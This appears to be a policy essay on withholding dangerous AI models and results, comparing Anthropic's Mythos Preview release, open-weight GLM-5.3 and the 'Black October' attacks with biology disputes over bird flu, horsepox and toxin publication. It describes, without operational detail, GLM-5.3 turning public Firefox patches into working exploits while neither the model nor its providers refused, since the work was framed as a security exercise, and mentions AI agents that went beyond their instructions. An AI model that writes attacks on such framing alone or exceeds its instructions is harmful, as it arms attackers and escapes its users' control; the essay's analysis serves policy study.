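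In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) criticized Anthropic for giving no false-alarm rate for the model's raw output. The essay noted that similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in code that programmers had already fixed. Anthropic partly answered this in May by reporting that about 90% of findings were genuine, but that figure covered only findings the model had rated as serious, and curl's results in the autumn were much worse. The essay also said that such models do best on widely used software that resembles their training data. If so, giving the largest vendors access first suited the model's strengths, but obscure software in factories or hospitals may have benefited much less.

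A shortage of computing power could also explain the small launch, which would then not really have been restraint. In its May and June posts, Anthropic gave the lack of safeguards as its reason and did not mention capacity. A chip shortage would explain the small April launch and wider June release about as well as unfinished safeguards would. It fits less well with the free use Anthropic offered its partners, since a company short of chips would normally sell its capacity to the highest bidders. Both motives may have played a part, and only Anthropic's capacity records could show how much each mattered.

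### When attackers could download a similar model

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai is only one company, but attackers need only one comparable model. At that point, at least 60% of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch.

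A run of alarming disclosures followed two months later, which security experts named "Black October". The most serious concerned two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, as Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. Researchers had found the flaws, which were about ten years old, with the help of AI models. Website owners rushed to patch them, governments issued warnings and some sites went offline for a time, according to International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026). On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws, but on 26 October it listed them as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them.

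As far as anyone knows, researchers found these flaws before attackers did, which was the aim of Project Glasswing. But PHP is the kind of software it was meant to protect, and the flaws were still there more than six months after the project began. The computer scientist Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up. Yang thought this might be temporary, because AI could one day install patches automatically.

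Black October is weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular. The label covers several kinds of trouble, including human error and AI agents that went beyond their instructions. Criminals used AI in some of the attacks. Lake reports, for example, that a hacker used an AI penetration-testing system called ARTEX from late September to early October. To blame such an attack on the spread of open-weight models, investigators would have to know which model the attacker's tool ran on and whether an older one would have been enough. If the attacker used a downloaded model, they often can't find this out.

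VulnCheck linked 442 flaws in the public catalogue to discoveries by Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But the low number could equally be a sign of success, since a flaw that defenders find and patch first should be of little use to attackers. The count also excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not made public, some of which attackers may find for themselves.

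### Patches as instructions for attackers

A security fix can help attackers, because open-source developers usually publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix. The time between publication and update is called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap.

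A team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model succeeded against all six. It built a web page that read files from visitors' computers without requiring them to click or download anything. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials. Neither the model nor its providers refused any of the work, although only its description as a security exercise distinguished it from a real attack.

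A published fix alone was not enough for GLM-5.3 to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. It also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla repaired that flaw in the release of 27 October after the team reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Google's Chrome browser, where the attempt cost about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

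Firefox was among the best-documented successes of Project Glasswing. Mozilla's 271 repairs in the spring presumably closed off many possible attacks, but a free model could still break into the browser in the autumn. The study also suggests that early access had a benefit the patch counts don't measure, because when Mozilla published its fixes, few attackers had the skill or the model to exploit the flaws they revealed before users updated. Publishing a fix has been riskier since late August, and this also applies to fixes for the thousands of flaws still in Anthropic's backlog. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the attacks in the study took less than two days.

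### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about Mythos Preview had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He thought security incidents would clearly have increased, but that an existing trend would have sped up rather than jumped suddenly.

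Black October began soon afterwards. On 30 October Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" needed a clearer definition and was perhaps the wrong word for the expensive, forced change coming in how the industry handles software. Lambert also wrote that people who had described a new era of instability in measured terms deserved more credit. But the trouble had so far fallen mainly on the companies that run large digital services, and public infrastructure had not gone down. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page.

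One reply is that the weeks after GLM-5.3's release were quiet partly because the restriction had given defenders time to prepare, so the quiet is not evidence that the restriction was unnecessary. In April, almost none of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were patched. By the end of August, Project Glasswing's partners had spent nearly five months on their code, Mozilla had made its repairs, and many organisations outside the project had begun to check their own systems with publicly available models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that the project gave defenders a head start in finding flaws before malicious actors had similar models.

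The reply is reasonable, but the known repairs are too few to support it on their own. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, PHP still had its decade-old flaws, and Firefox was still open to attack. If serious damage stayed rare while so much remained unrepaired, something else must also have limited it. Perhaps criminals are slow to adopt new tools, or have easier ways to make money. Either explanation would support Lambert's case, because it would also have applied in April. The reply therefore depends largely on repairs the partners made in their own products, which outsiders cannot count.

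Lambert's comparison is also weak on timing. By 30 October attackers had had GLM-5.3 for about two months. They would have had an open-weight Mythos Preview for almost seven, starting when defenders were least prepared. Defenders everywhere would also have had it, including the small teams that Project Glasswing left out. But Landolt and colleagues' model suggests that giving both sides the same tool at once favours the side with fewer steps to complete.

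Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by having GLM-5.3 attack the versions of important programs that were in use in April, before the partners' repairs. They would count how many of its successful exploits relied on flaws that partners had fixed by the end of August, and check how many computers had installed those fixes. If there were many such exploits and most computers had the fixes, the months of preparation prevented real attacks. If GLM-5.3 could exploit few of the flaws that the partners fixed, their work had little to do with the quiet period that followed. Only the partners have the necessary records, but Anthropic already surveys them and could ask when they fixed flaws as well as how many.

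Attack statistics would help with the rest. If preparation made the difference, attacks since August should have risen less on software that partners scanned than on similar software they did not scan. Researchers would have to account for Anthropic having chosen the most important software, which attracts more attacks anyway. When firms that investigate break-ins recover an attacker's tools, they could also record which model the tools used and whether the flaw already had a patch. Frequent attacks on long-patched flaws would point to slow installation of patches, which a longer restriction on Mythos Preview would have done little to fix.

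## Disputes over publishing dangerous biology

The public has known about Mythos Preview for only eight months, a short time to judge what withholding it achieved. Biologists have argued for much longer about whether to publish results that might help somebody cause an epidemic. They call such work dual-use research because its results can be used to protect people or to harm them. Nobody can take back a published paper, just as nobody can take back an open-weight model. The best-known disputes go back to 2001, so people have had years to misuse what scientists published and to work around what they withheld.

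### Two results published in full

In 2001 a team in Canberra led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. They had been trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, a serious farm pest in Australia. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and many readers feared that somebody would try something similar with smallpox. The researchers had consulted their institutions and decided to publish in full. Two other Australian immunologists then wrote to the journal that experts could have predicted the result from earlier papers. If they were right, secrecy would have hidden little from specialists, though the press coverage certainly brought the idea to many non-specialists.

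In 2003 a team at Saint Louis University that was studying defences against biological weapons built on the work. It reported an even deadlier mousepox virus, along with a combination of treatments that protected mice from it. Both supporters and critics of openness can cite this study as evidence.

The second case concerned the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. In October 2005, one American team published the last part of the virus's genetic sequence in Nature, and a team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in Science that it had rebuilt the virus. Shortly beforehand, officials had asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel of outside experts, whether the papers should be published, and the board unanimously said yes. Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, wrote that he would have published the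 CDC's paper even if the board had said no, unless the government had classified it. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy protested in The New York Times that the sequence was in effect the design of a weapon. By then little was left to withhold, because the sequencing team had been publishing the genome in instalments since 1997.

### The bird flu papers

The board's next big case, over the bird flu H5N1, went differently. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from direct contact with birds. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that health officials feared it might one day spread easily between people.

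In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, and the editors asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

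The board had no legal power over either journal. Its members spent five and a half weeks on the question, including more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details others would need to repeat the experiments. Their main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the likely benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. They worried less, at least at first, about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. The NIH accepted the advice, and both journals held the papers back.

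This was a very late stage to start. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project after submission. In 2007 the board had proposed a system for catching such projects earlier, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. By then Fouchier had described his work to a hall full of influenza researchers, and editors and advisers had read both manuscripts.

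In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but said governments and scientists needed time to discuss it. The moratorium covered new experiments but not the two papers.

### How the request to remove details collapsed

At a meeting called by the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, 22 experts agreed to extend the moratorium and to publish both papers in full later, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that reports on infectious disease. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reported that the group also agreed that research on how H5N1 spreads was critical and should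 continue. But the 22 included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them, so their agreement is weak evidence that a neutral group would have decided the same. *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, a commentary written soon afterwards, asked whether later talks would give a hearing to people who thought the risks of the research outweighed its benefits.

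Removing the details also failed because nobody had a working system for sharing them only with people who had a legitimate need, such as officials who watch for dangerous strains of flu. The board had never meant to hide the details from those people. It was still asking for such a system in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), where it warned that many of the obstacles were legal. Without one, the journals could either publish the details to the whole world or keep them from almost everybody who could use them for protection.

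The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors, and heard a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought that Fouchier's altered virus did not seem both highly harmful and able to spread through the air, and that the paper would therefore not immediately help an attacker. They believed the findings could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccines to stockpile, and they feared that American censorship would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating.

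The six dissenters concluded from the same data that the altered virus was about as harmful as the original and that someone could soon misuse the paper. They doubted that wild viruses would evolve as the virus had in the laboratory. They also pointed out that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading flu, regardless of what laboratories knew about its genes.

The reversal supports openness less than it first appears to. The majority had mainly changed their view of what Fouchier had made, and his own dramatic description in Malta had helped cause the alarm. The board still said that the paper should leave out any further information that would help somebody build a virus that was both highly harmful and airborne.

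### A licence to publish

Dutch ministers also said that Fouchier needed an export permit to send the details outside the European Union, even in a scientific journal. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw export control as its only instrument, according to a presentation hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a permit. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the permit in April 2012.

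Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeal judges held there had been nothing to decide, because Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it. So four years after the conference in Malta, Dutch scientists still had no clear answer on whether the state could require a licence for a paper like his.

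Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and Science published Fouchier's in June. The board's request had delayed them by about five and seven months, or less after subtracting the time ordinary review would have taken. There is no sign that anyone else published the missing details in the meantime. A Chinese team published a similar study in May 2013, so at least one other laboratory could do such work. The delay kept nothing from the public permanently, but it gave the authors time to correct misunderstandings and the US government time to write its first general policy on dual-use research, which it released on the day the board reconvened.

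The moratorium did better. Its signatories promised to pause for 60 days but extended the pause to a year, ending it in January 2013. It probably lasted because it covered experiments that nobody had yet done, and because all the leading laboratories had joined, so none fell behind another by waiting. Waiting was also in their interest, since many depended on governments that were still writing the rules.

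### US policy moves from papers to grants

Since 2012, American policy has focused much more on which experiments the government funds than on what scientists may publish. The central term, gain-of-function research, broadly means any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but in these disputes it usually means making a pathogen more harmful or more contagious.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
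|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Funding agencies review work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it may have any of seven worrying results |
| February 2013 | Health department rules for H5N1 | Some projects need approval from above the agency that would fund them |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
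| December 2017 | Health department review | The pause ends for that department, which now reviews projects likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Government suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until it writes a new policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | A ban on such funding replaces the 2024 rules |

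Laboratory accidents, not publications, prompted the 2014 pause. That year US government laboratories reported mistakenly shipping live anthrax, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminating a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict.

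Epstein reports that under the review system that followed the pause, the health department considered only four proposals in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third, and refused the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

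Covid-19 made the subject far more political, because the NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the city where the pandemic began. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence for or against a laboratory origin. The ambiguity of "gain-of-function" made the argument worse. Senator Rand Paul and the NIH's Anthony Fauci clashed over whether the agency had funded such research in Wuhan, but Paul was using the term's broad meaning and Fauci the narrow one from the review rules.

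The United States Government (2026) issued the current policy on 20 July. It forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, including recreating an extinct agent, if serious harm to society could result. Projects that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent panel is satisfied that they won't. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

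Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to put all this into practice, and the suspension from 2025 continues until they do. In July, the NIH told researchers that paused projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the wording is too vague for researchers to know what the government will fund (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

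The new policy only suggests that journals "consider" setting up a special review for risky papers, and leaves the decision to them. The funding ban would probably have stopped both bird flu studies, since the NIH paid for them, and perhaps the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. It would not have affected the mousepox work in Australia. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded research in the United States.

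### A toxin sequence that stayed secret

In one case, researchers did withhold a result for as long as they intended. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported finding what looked like a new botulinum toxin in a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins made for each type. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against this toxin, which the researchers named type H. After consulting federal agencies, they and the Journal of Infectious Diseases announced the discovery but held back the genetic sequence until someone knew how to treat the poisoning.

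The sequence stayed out of public databases for roughly a year. Nobody else released it, because the bacterium came from a single patient and one laboratory controlled the samples. In the terms of Bostrom and colleagues' game, only one person was able to release it. By contrast, the bird flu papers had been through two competing laboratories, two journals and an international meeting before anyone decided what to do with them.

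The danger later turned out to be smaller than it had looked. By 2015 CDC scientists had tested the toxin and reported that it was a hybrid of known types and that the existing type A antitoxin could neutralise it. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, called it HA, a name that reflects its relation to type A. Barash and Arnon were both co-authors.

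The secrecy worked, but it may have protected the public from very little. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* discusses how withholding the sequence may even have raised the risk. The researchers had told everyone that a poison with no known antidote existed, while scientists outside a small circle could neither check the claim nor start work on a treatment. The researchers could have reduced this problem without publishing the sequence by sending samples sooner to a few trusted laboratories, which is how the error eventually came to light.

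Even so, their decision was reasonable given what they knew in 2013. If the antitoxins had really failed, a year's delay would have given others time to develop a new one, and waiting did little harm. They had also named a testable condition for ending the secrecy, whereas the bird flu board had asked for details to be removed without a plan for when or how anyone would get them.

### Horsepox and the journals that refused it

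Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. A University of Alberta team led by David Evans recreated it from synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American company, funded the work because it hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics were alarmed because a published account might help somebody recreate smallpox itself, which survives only in two guarded laboratories.

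Science and Nature Communications both rejected the paper. Science told the authors that it offered too little new biology to justify the administrative burden of handling a dual-use paper. PLOS ONE then sent it to its committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018.

The refusals changed very little, though they probably delayed publication by some months and kept the paper out of a more prestigious journal. Evans had told a WHO committee about the work in November 2016, and newspapers had covered it in July 2017, so anyone interested already knew that it was possible, and the paper added the details. Authors can submit to one journal after another, so the least worried editor decides whether a paper is published, just as the most optimistic developer decides whether a model is released in the unilateralist's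 curse. The bird flu papers were delayed in 2012 because both journals and both groups of authors agreed to wait.

The expected benefit was also slow to arrive. When mpox, another relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, health authorities relied on a vaccine that regulators had already approved, while Tonix's horsepox vaccine was still in development. Tonix's vaccine may still prove useful, but the argument for publishing in 2018 was partly that the world needed a better vaccine, and critics had said at the time that it already had one. Today's US ban on paying for the recreation of extinct agents would probably not have prevented this project, because a private company financed it and a Canadian university did the work.

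### Did openness help?

Defenders of publication made their strongest claims about surveillance. Fouchier wanted countries with H5N1 to know which mutations to look for, so that they could "act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks", as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him. Such research did inform surveillance to some extent. In 2012 the CDC issued a list of genetic changes for surveillance laboratories to watch for, and in 2014 its scientists wrote that such studies had helped them assess new strains, including some from human cases in Cambodia. The CDC was not a disinterested judge, since it had done similar research, but it was one of the few bodies that could say whether the information was useful in practice.

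The dissenters on the board also had a point, because knowing which mutations to look for is of little use when nobody is testing the animals. H5N1 was detected in American dairy cattle in March 2024, after spreading unnoticed for probably several months. Better monitoring of farms would have helped more in that case than any paper on ferret experiments.

The claim that publication helped vaccine research is harder to judge, because people often confuse the benefits of research with those of publishing it. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, scientists found that the new vaccine also protected mice against the 1918 virus. This was reassuring because it meant that many people were becoming less vulnerable to the older virus. But the experiment required only that a few secure laboratories have the 1918 virus, not that its full sequence be public. Publication did help by letting many more groups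 study the virus's genes, though nobody has worked out how much of what they learned a smaller group with access would have discovered.

Independent checking worked well in these disputes, but it too required giving access to only a small group. CDC scientists corrected the alarming claims about type H after they gained access to the toxin. The advisory board revised its view of the ferret experiments after questioning Fouchier in a closed meeting. In both cases the first account had exaggerated the danger, and a developer that withholds something on its own judgement alone may overestimate the danger for years.

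### Did it do harm?

Critics of publication mainly feared that someone would deliberately copy the work. No one is known to have attacked people with a virus or toxin based on any of these papers. Fouchier argued that terrorists had "much, much easier" options than a modified bird flu, and nothing since has contradicted him.

No catastrophic attack has followed the bird flu papers in the 14 years since they were published. That is too short a time to rule out a risk small enough to be plausible but large enough to matter. If publication had created a 1% chance of such an attack each year, the chance of seeing none so far would still be 87%, and most people would consider a 1% annual risk of a pandemic intolerable. The 14 years are better evidence against much larger risks. At 10% a year, the chance of seeing no attack would be only 23%.

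Outsiders might not know about preparations for an attack, either. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons, and Western governments learned its true extent only when scientists defected. The risk from a paper can also grow with time. In 2012, readers needed rare skills and expensive equipment to use such a paper, but improvements in laboratory tools have since made the same text useful to more people.

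Careless copying is a different danger, and depends more on how many laboratories do such work than on what journals print. The accidents of 2014 happened at some of the best-run facilities in the United States and had nothing to do with newly published papers. A paper can still add to the danger by encouraging more groups to enter the field, as the mousepox study encouraged the team in Saint Louis. But once a capable laboratory knows an experiment can succeed, a journal will not stop it by removing a few details, while a funder can by refusing to pay. The US government therefore had a good reason to shift its attention from papers to grants.

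The dispute over H5N1 also showed that results are hard to suppress once several people have them. The request to remove details lasted a few months, the Dutch licence did not prevent publication, and the horsepox paper went to a third journal after two refused it. The influenza researchers' moratorium lasted a year because it began before the next experiments did, much as geneticists had agreed to wait before their Asilomar meeting in 1975. The exception is the type H sequence, which stayed secret because the only people who had it decided to withhold it before publishing anything.

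## How far the biological record applies to AI models

The disputes in biology are a good guide to AI releases only if dangerous papers and dangerous models spread, do harm and allow repairs in similar ways. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a way to compare fields on these points. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Gokaslan, one of the students who copied the model, objected to a delay of several months because people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that disclosure practices designed for software flaws would suit AI.

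### Who gains more from publication

Publishing a risky result helps both attackers and defenders, and the framework compares how much each gains. It leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so a result could be worth publishing even if it helps attackers more.

Attackers gain little from a published result if they would have discovered it themselves or got it from other attackers, or if they lack the skill to use it. The people who gain most can use the result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe them as being in the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who is in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and a model's weights help those who could not afford to train it.

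Defenders' gains also depend on what they already knew and can use, but defenders need a fix as well, and sometimes none exists. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, can help a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter. In other cases the fix is too expensive to be widely adopted. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

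Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, because nobody would hold back if a rival's upcoming publication were a good enough excuse. But a single developer can't use the framework to estimate how much its own restraint will achieve unless it adds the catch-up lag.

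### A software flaw, a virus and an AI model

The table applies the framework's questions to three kinds of knowledge.

| Question | Software flaw | Way to make a virus more dangerous | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Rarely, without an advanced laboratory | Few can train one, but anyone can wait for an open-weight follower |
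| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once somebody has written the exploit | Only with skill, equipment and materials | Often with little skill, because the model does much of the work |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | For some viruses a vaccine or drug, for others nothing | It depends on the misuse |
| Does the fix spread? | Often by automatic update | Slowly, because people need doses | Quickly for some software, slowly where people must change their habits |

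A general-purpose model is hard to classify because it has so many uses. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI mainly to imitate people, and they thought this would be harder to defend against than an attack on software. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from recognising colleagues by their voices. Detectors help only partly. When Grover's developers used its detector to filter the model's fake articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases.

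Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying skill was attacking software, the field in which they thought fixes were easiest. Their reasoning suggests that giving defenders the model first should have worked well. It apparently did for companies that repair their own products, but not for most open-source software. The argument about software flaws depends on somebody being free to write each patch, and overloaded open-source maintainers could not keep up.

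### Which differences favour restraint

A published paper is as final as an open-weight release, but the developer of a hosted model can still correct a mistake. This weakens the case for withholding a hosted model, although attackers keep whatever they have already made with it. A paper also gives every reader the same information, while a hosted model can help with vaccine research and refuse to help make a virus more dangerous, if its filters can tell the requests apart. For open weights, however, the biological record applies almost directly.

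How long a developer should wait depends partly on how long defences take to prepare. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw in days. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, even though they were developed at record speed. A five-month head start can therefore be valuable in software but is probably too short to prepare for a new virus. If a model's main danger is biological, a short delay achieves little unless the developer uses it to improve safeguards. Withholding the dangerous ability for years would help more, if other developers didn't release it sooner.

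A biological attack is also harder to carry out than an attack on software. Readers of the bird flu papers needed skill and equipment to misuse them, which may be the main reason nobody is known to have done so. An attack on software needs no laboratory, and a model can do most of the skilled work. Releasing such a model gives a dangerous ability to many people who could not have used a technical paper, and this favours restraint. The lack of known misuse in the 14 years since the bird flu papers is therefore poor evidence that publishing a powerful model's weights would be safe.

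A model that could guide a beginner through laboratory work would remove some but not all of biology's protection. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) pointed out that a biological threat can't do harm until somebody physically produces it. Society can therefore put a check at the point of production, whereas computer security has no equally clear place for one.

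Restraint is weaker in AI than in biology mainly because of how many competitors are close behind and what motivates them. The influenza moratorium held because all the leading laboratories joined it and had little to lose by waiting. AI developers are companies with large investments to recover, and several are racing towards the same abilities. GPT-5.5, for example, arrived soon after Mythos Preview. No leading developer can expect to be alone for as long as the Californian team that withheld the botulinum sequence.

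AI companies have one advantage over scientists because they can sell the use of a model without revealing how it works. Scientists build careers on publishing, and their journals usually expect them to share data and methods. For an AI company, keeping the weights private is therefore often good business, while withholding the product altogether is expensive. The comparison with biology also supports keeping the weights private more strongly than it supports withholding the product.

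### Leaving dangerous data out of Evo 2

Some AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as genomes or protein sequences, and their developers face the problems of both AI and biology. Most of these models are small and open-weight. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that they can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so any protection has to come largely from controls outside the model.

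Evo 2 is an AI model that can analyse and write DNA sequences. Its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from over 128,000 genomes, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. ScienceBlog reported that 16 viruses designed by such models, about 5.6% of those tested, multiplied and suppressed the bacteria they were meant to attack.

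Evo 2's developers published the model in full but excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. In their tests, the model performed poorly on these viruses, at some tasks no better than chance. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that later tests of the same approach in open-weight protein models found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

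This exclusion somewhat resembles the attempt to cut details from the bird flu papers, but it was better timed. Evo 2's developers acted before training, so they had no finished ability to keep secret. Their decision also let most biologists use the model at once, which withholding it would have prevented. However, the model is of little use to scientists who study the excluded viruses to protect people from them.

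### A flaw fixed before publication

In one recent case, researchers withheld a dangerous result just long enough for others to act on it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found that freely available AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of a known toxin that the software might miss. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested their systems and confirmed the problem. All this work took place on computers, so it did not establish how many of the altered proteins would be toxic.

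Microsoft's team treated the discovery like an unknown software flaw and asked the company's security staff how they handled such cases. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, when the team decided whom to tell, it reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be included. This reasoning applies the framework's question about what people could find alone.

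According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked quietly with suppliers and makers of screening software for ten months and distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world. A preprint followed in December 2024. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science on 2 October 2025, two years after the discovery. It reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to keep working.

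The fix helps only where suppliers screen their orders, and an open letter published by GEN (2026) called in June for mandatory screening. Screening also starts from known dangers. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins could be harmful will be a major challenge.

The journal did not publish the study's most sensitive data and software. IBBIS holds them and decides who may have them, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* calls this, to the company's knowledge, the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed such an arrangement. The American advisers who wanted to restrict the details of the bird flu papers in 2012 had no such system. Now that one exists, partial publication is much more realistic for the next dangerous paper.

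Most of the account of how well the project went comes from Microsoft and its partners, who have an interest in describing it as a success. Still, there are clear reasons they could act faster than the maintainers of open-source software. They had one type of flaw to fix, fairly few companies had to install the patch, and the suppliers already had a trade association of more than 40 members. Microsoft could also wait two years without losing a product or customers. The case is good evidence for withholding a result while the right people repair a flaw, but weaker evidence for withholding a model, because the AI tools that exposed the flaw were public throughout.

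### Who may use biological AI tools

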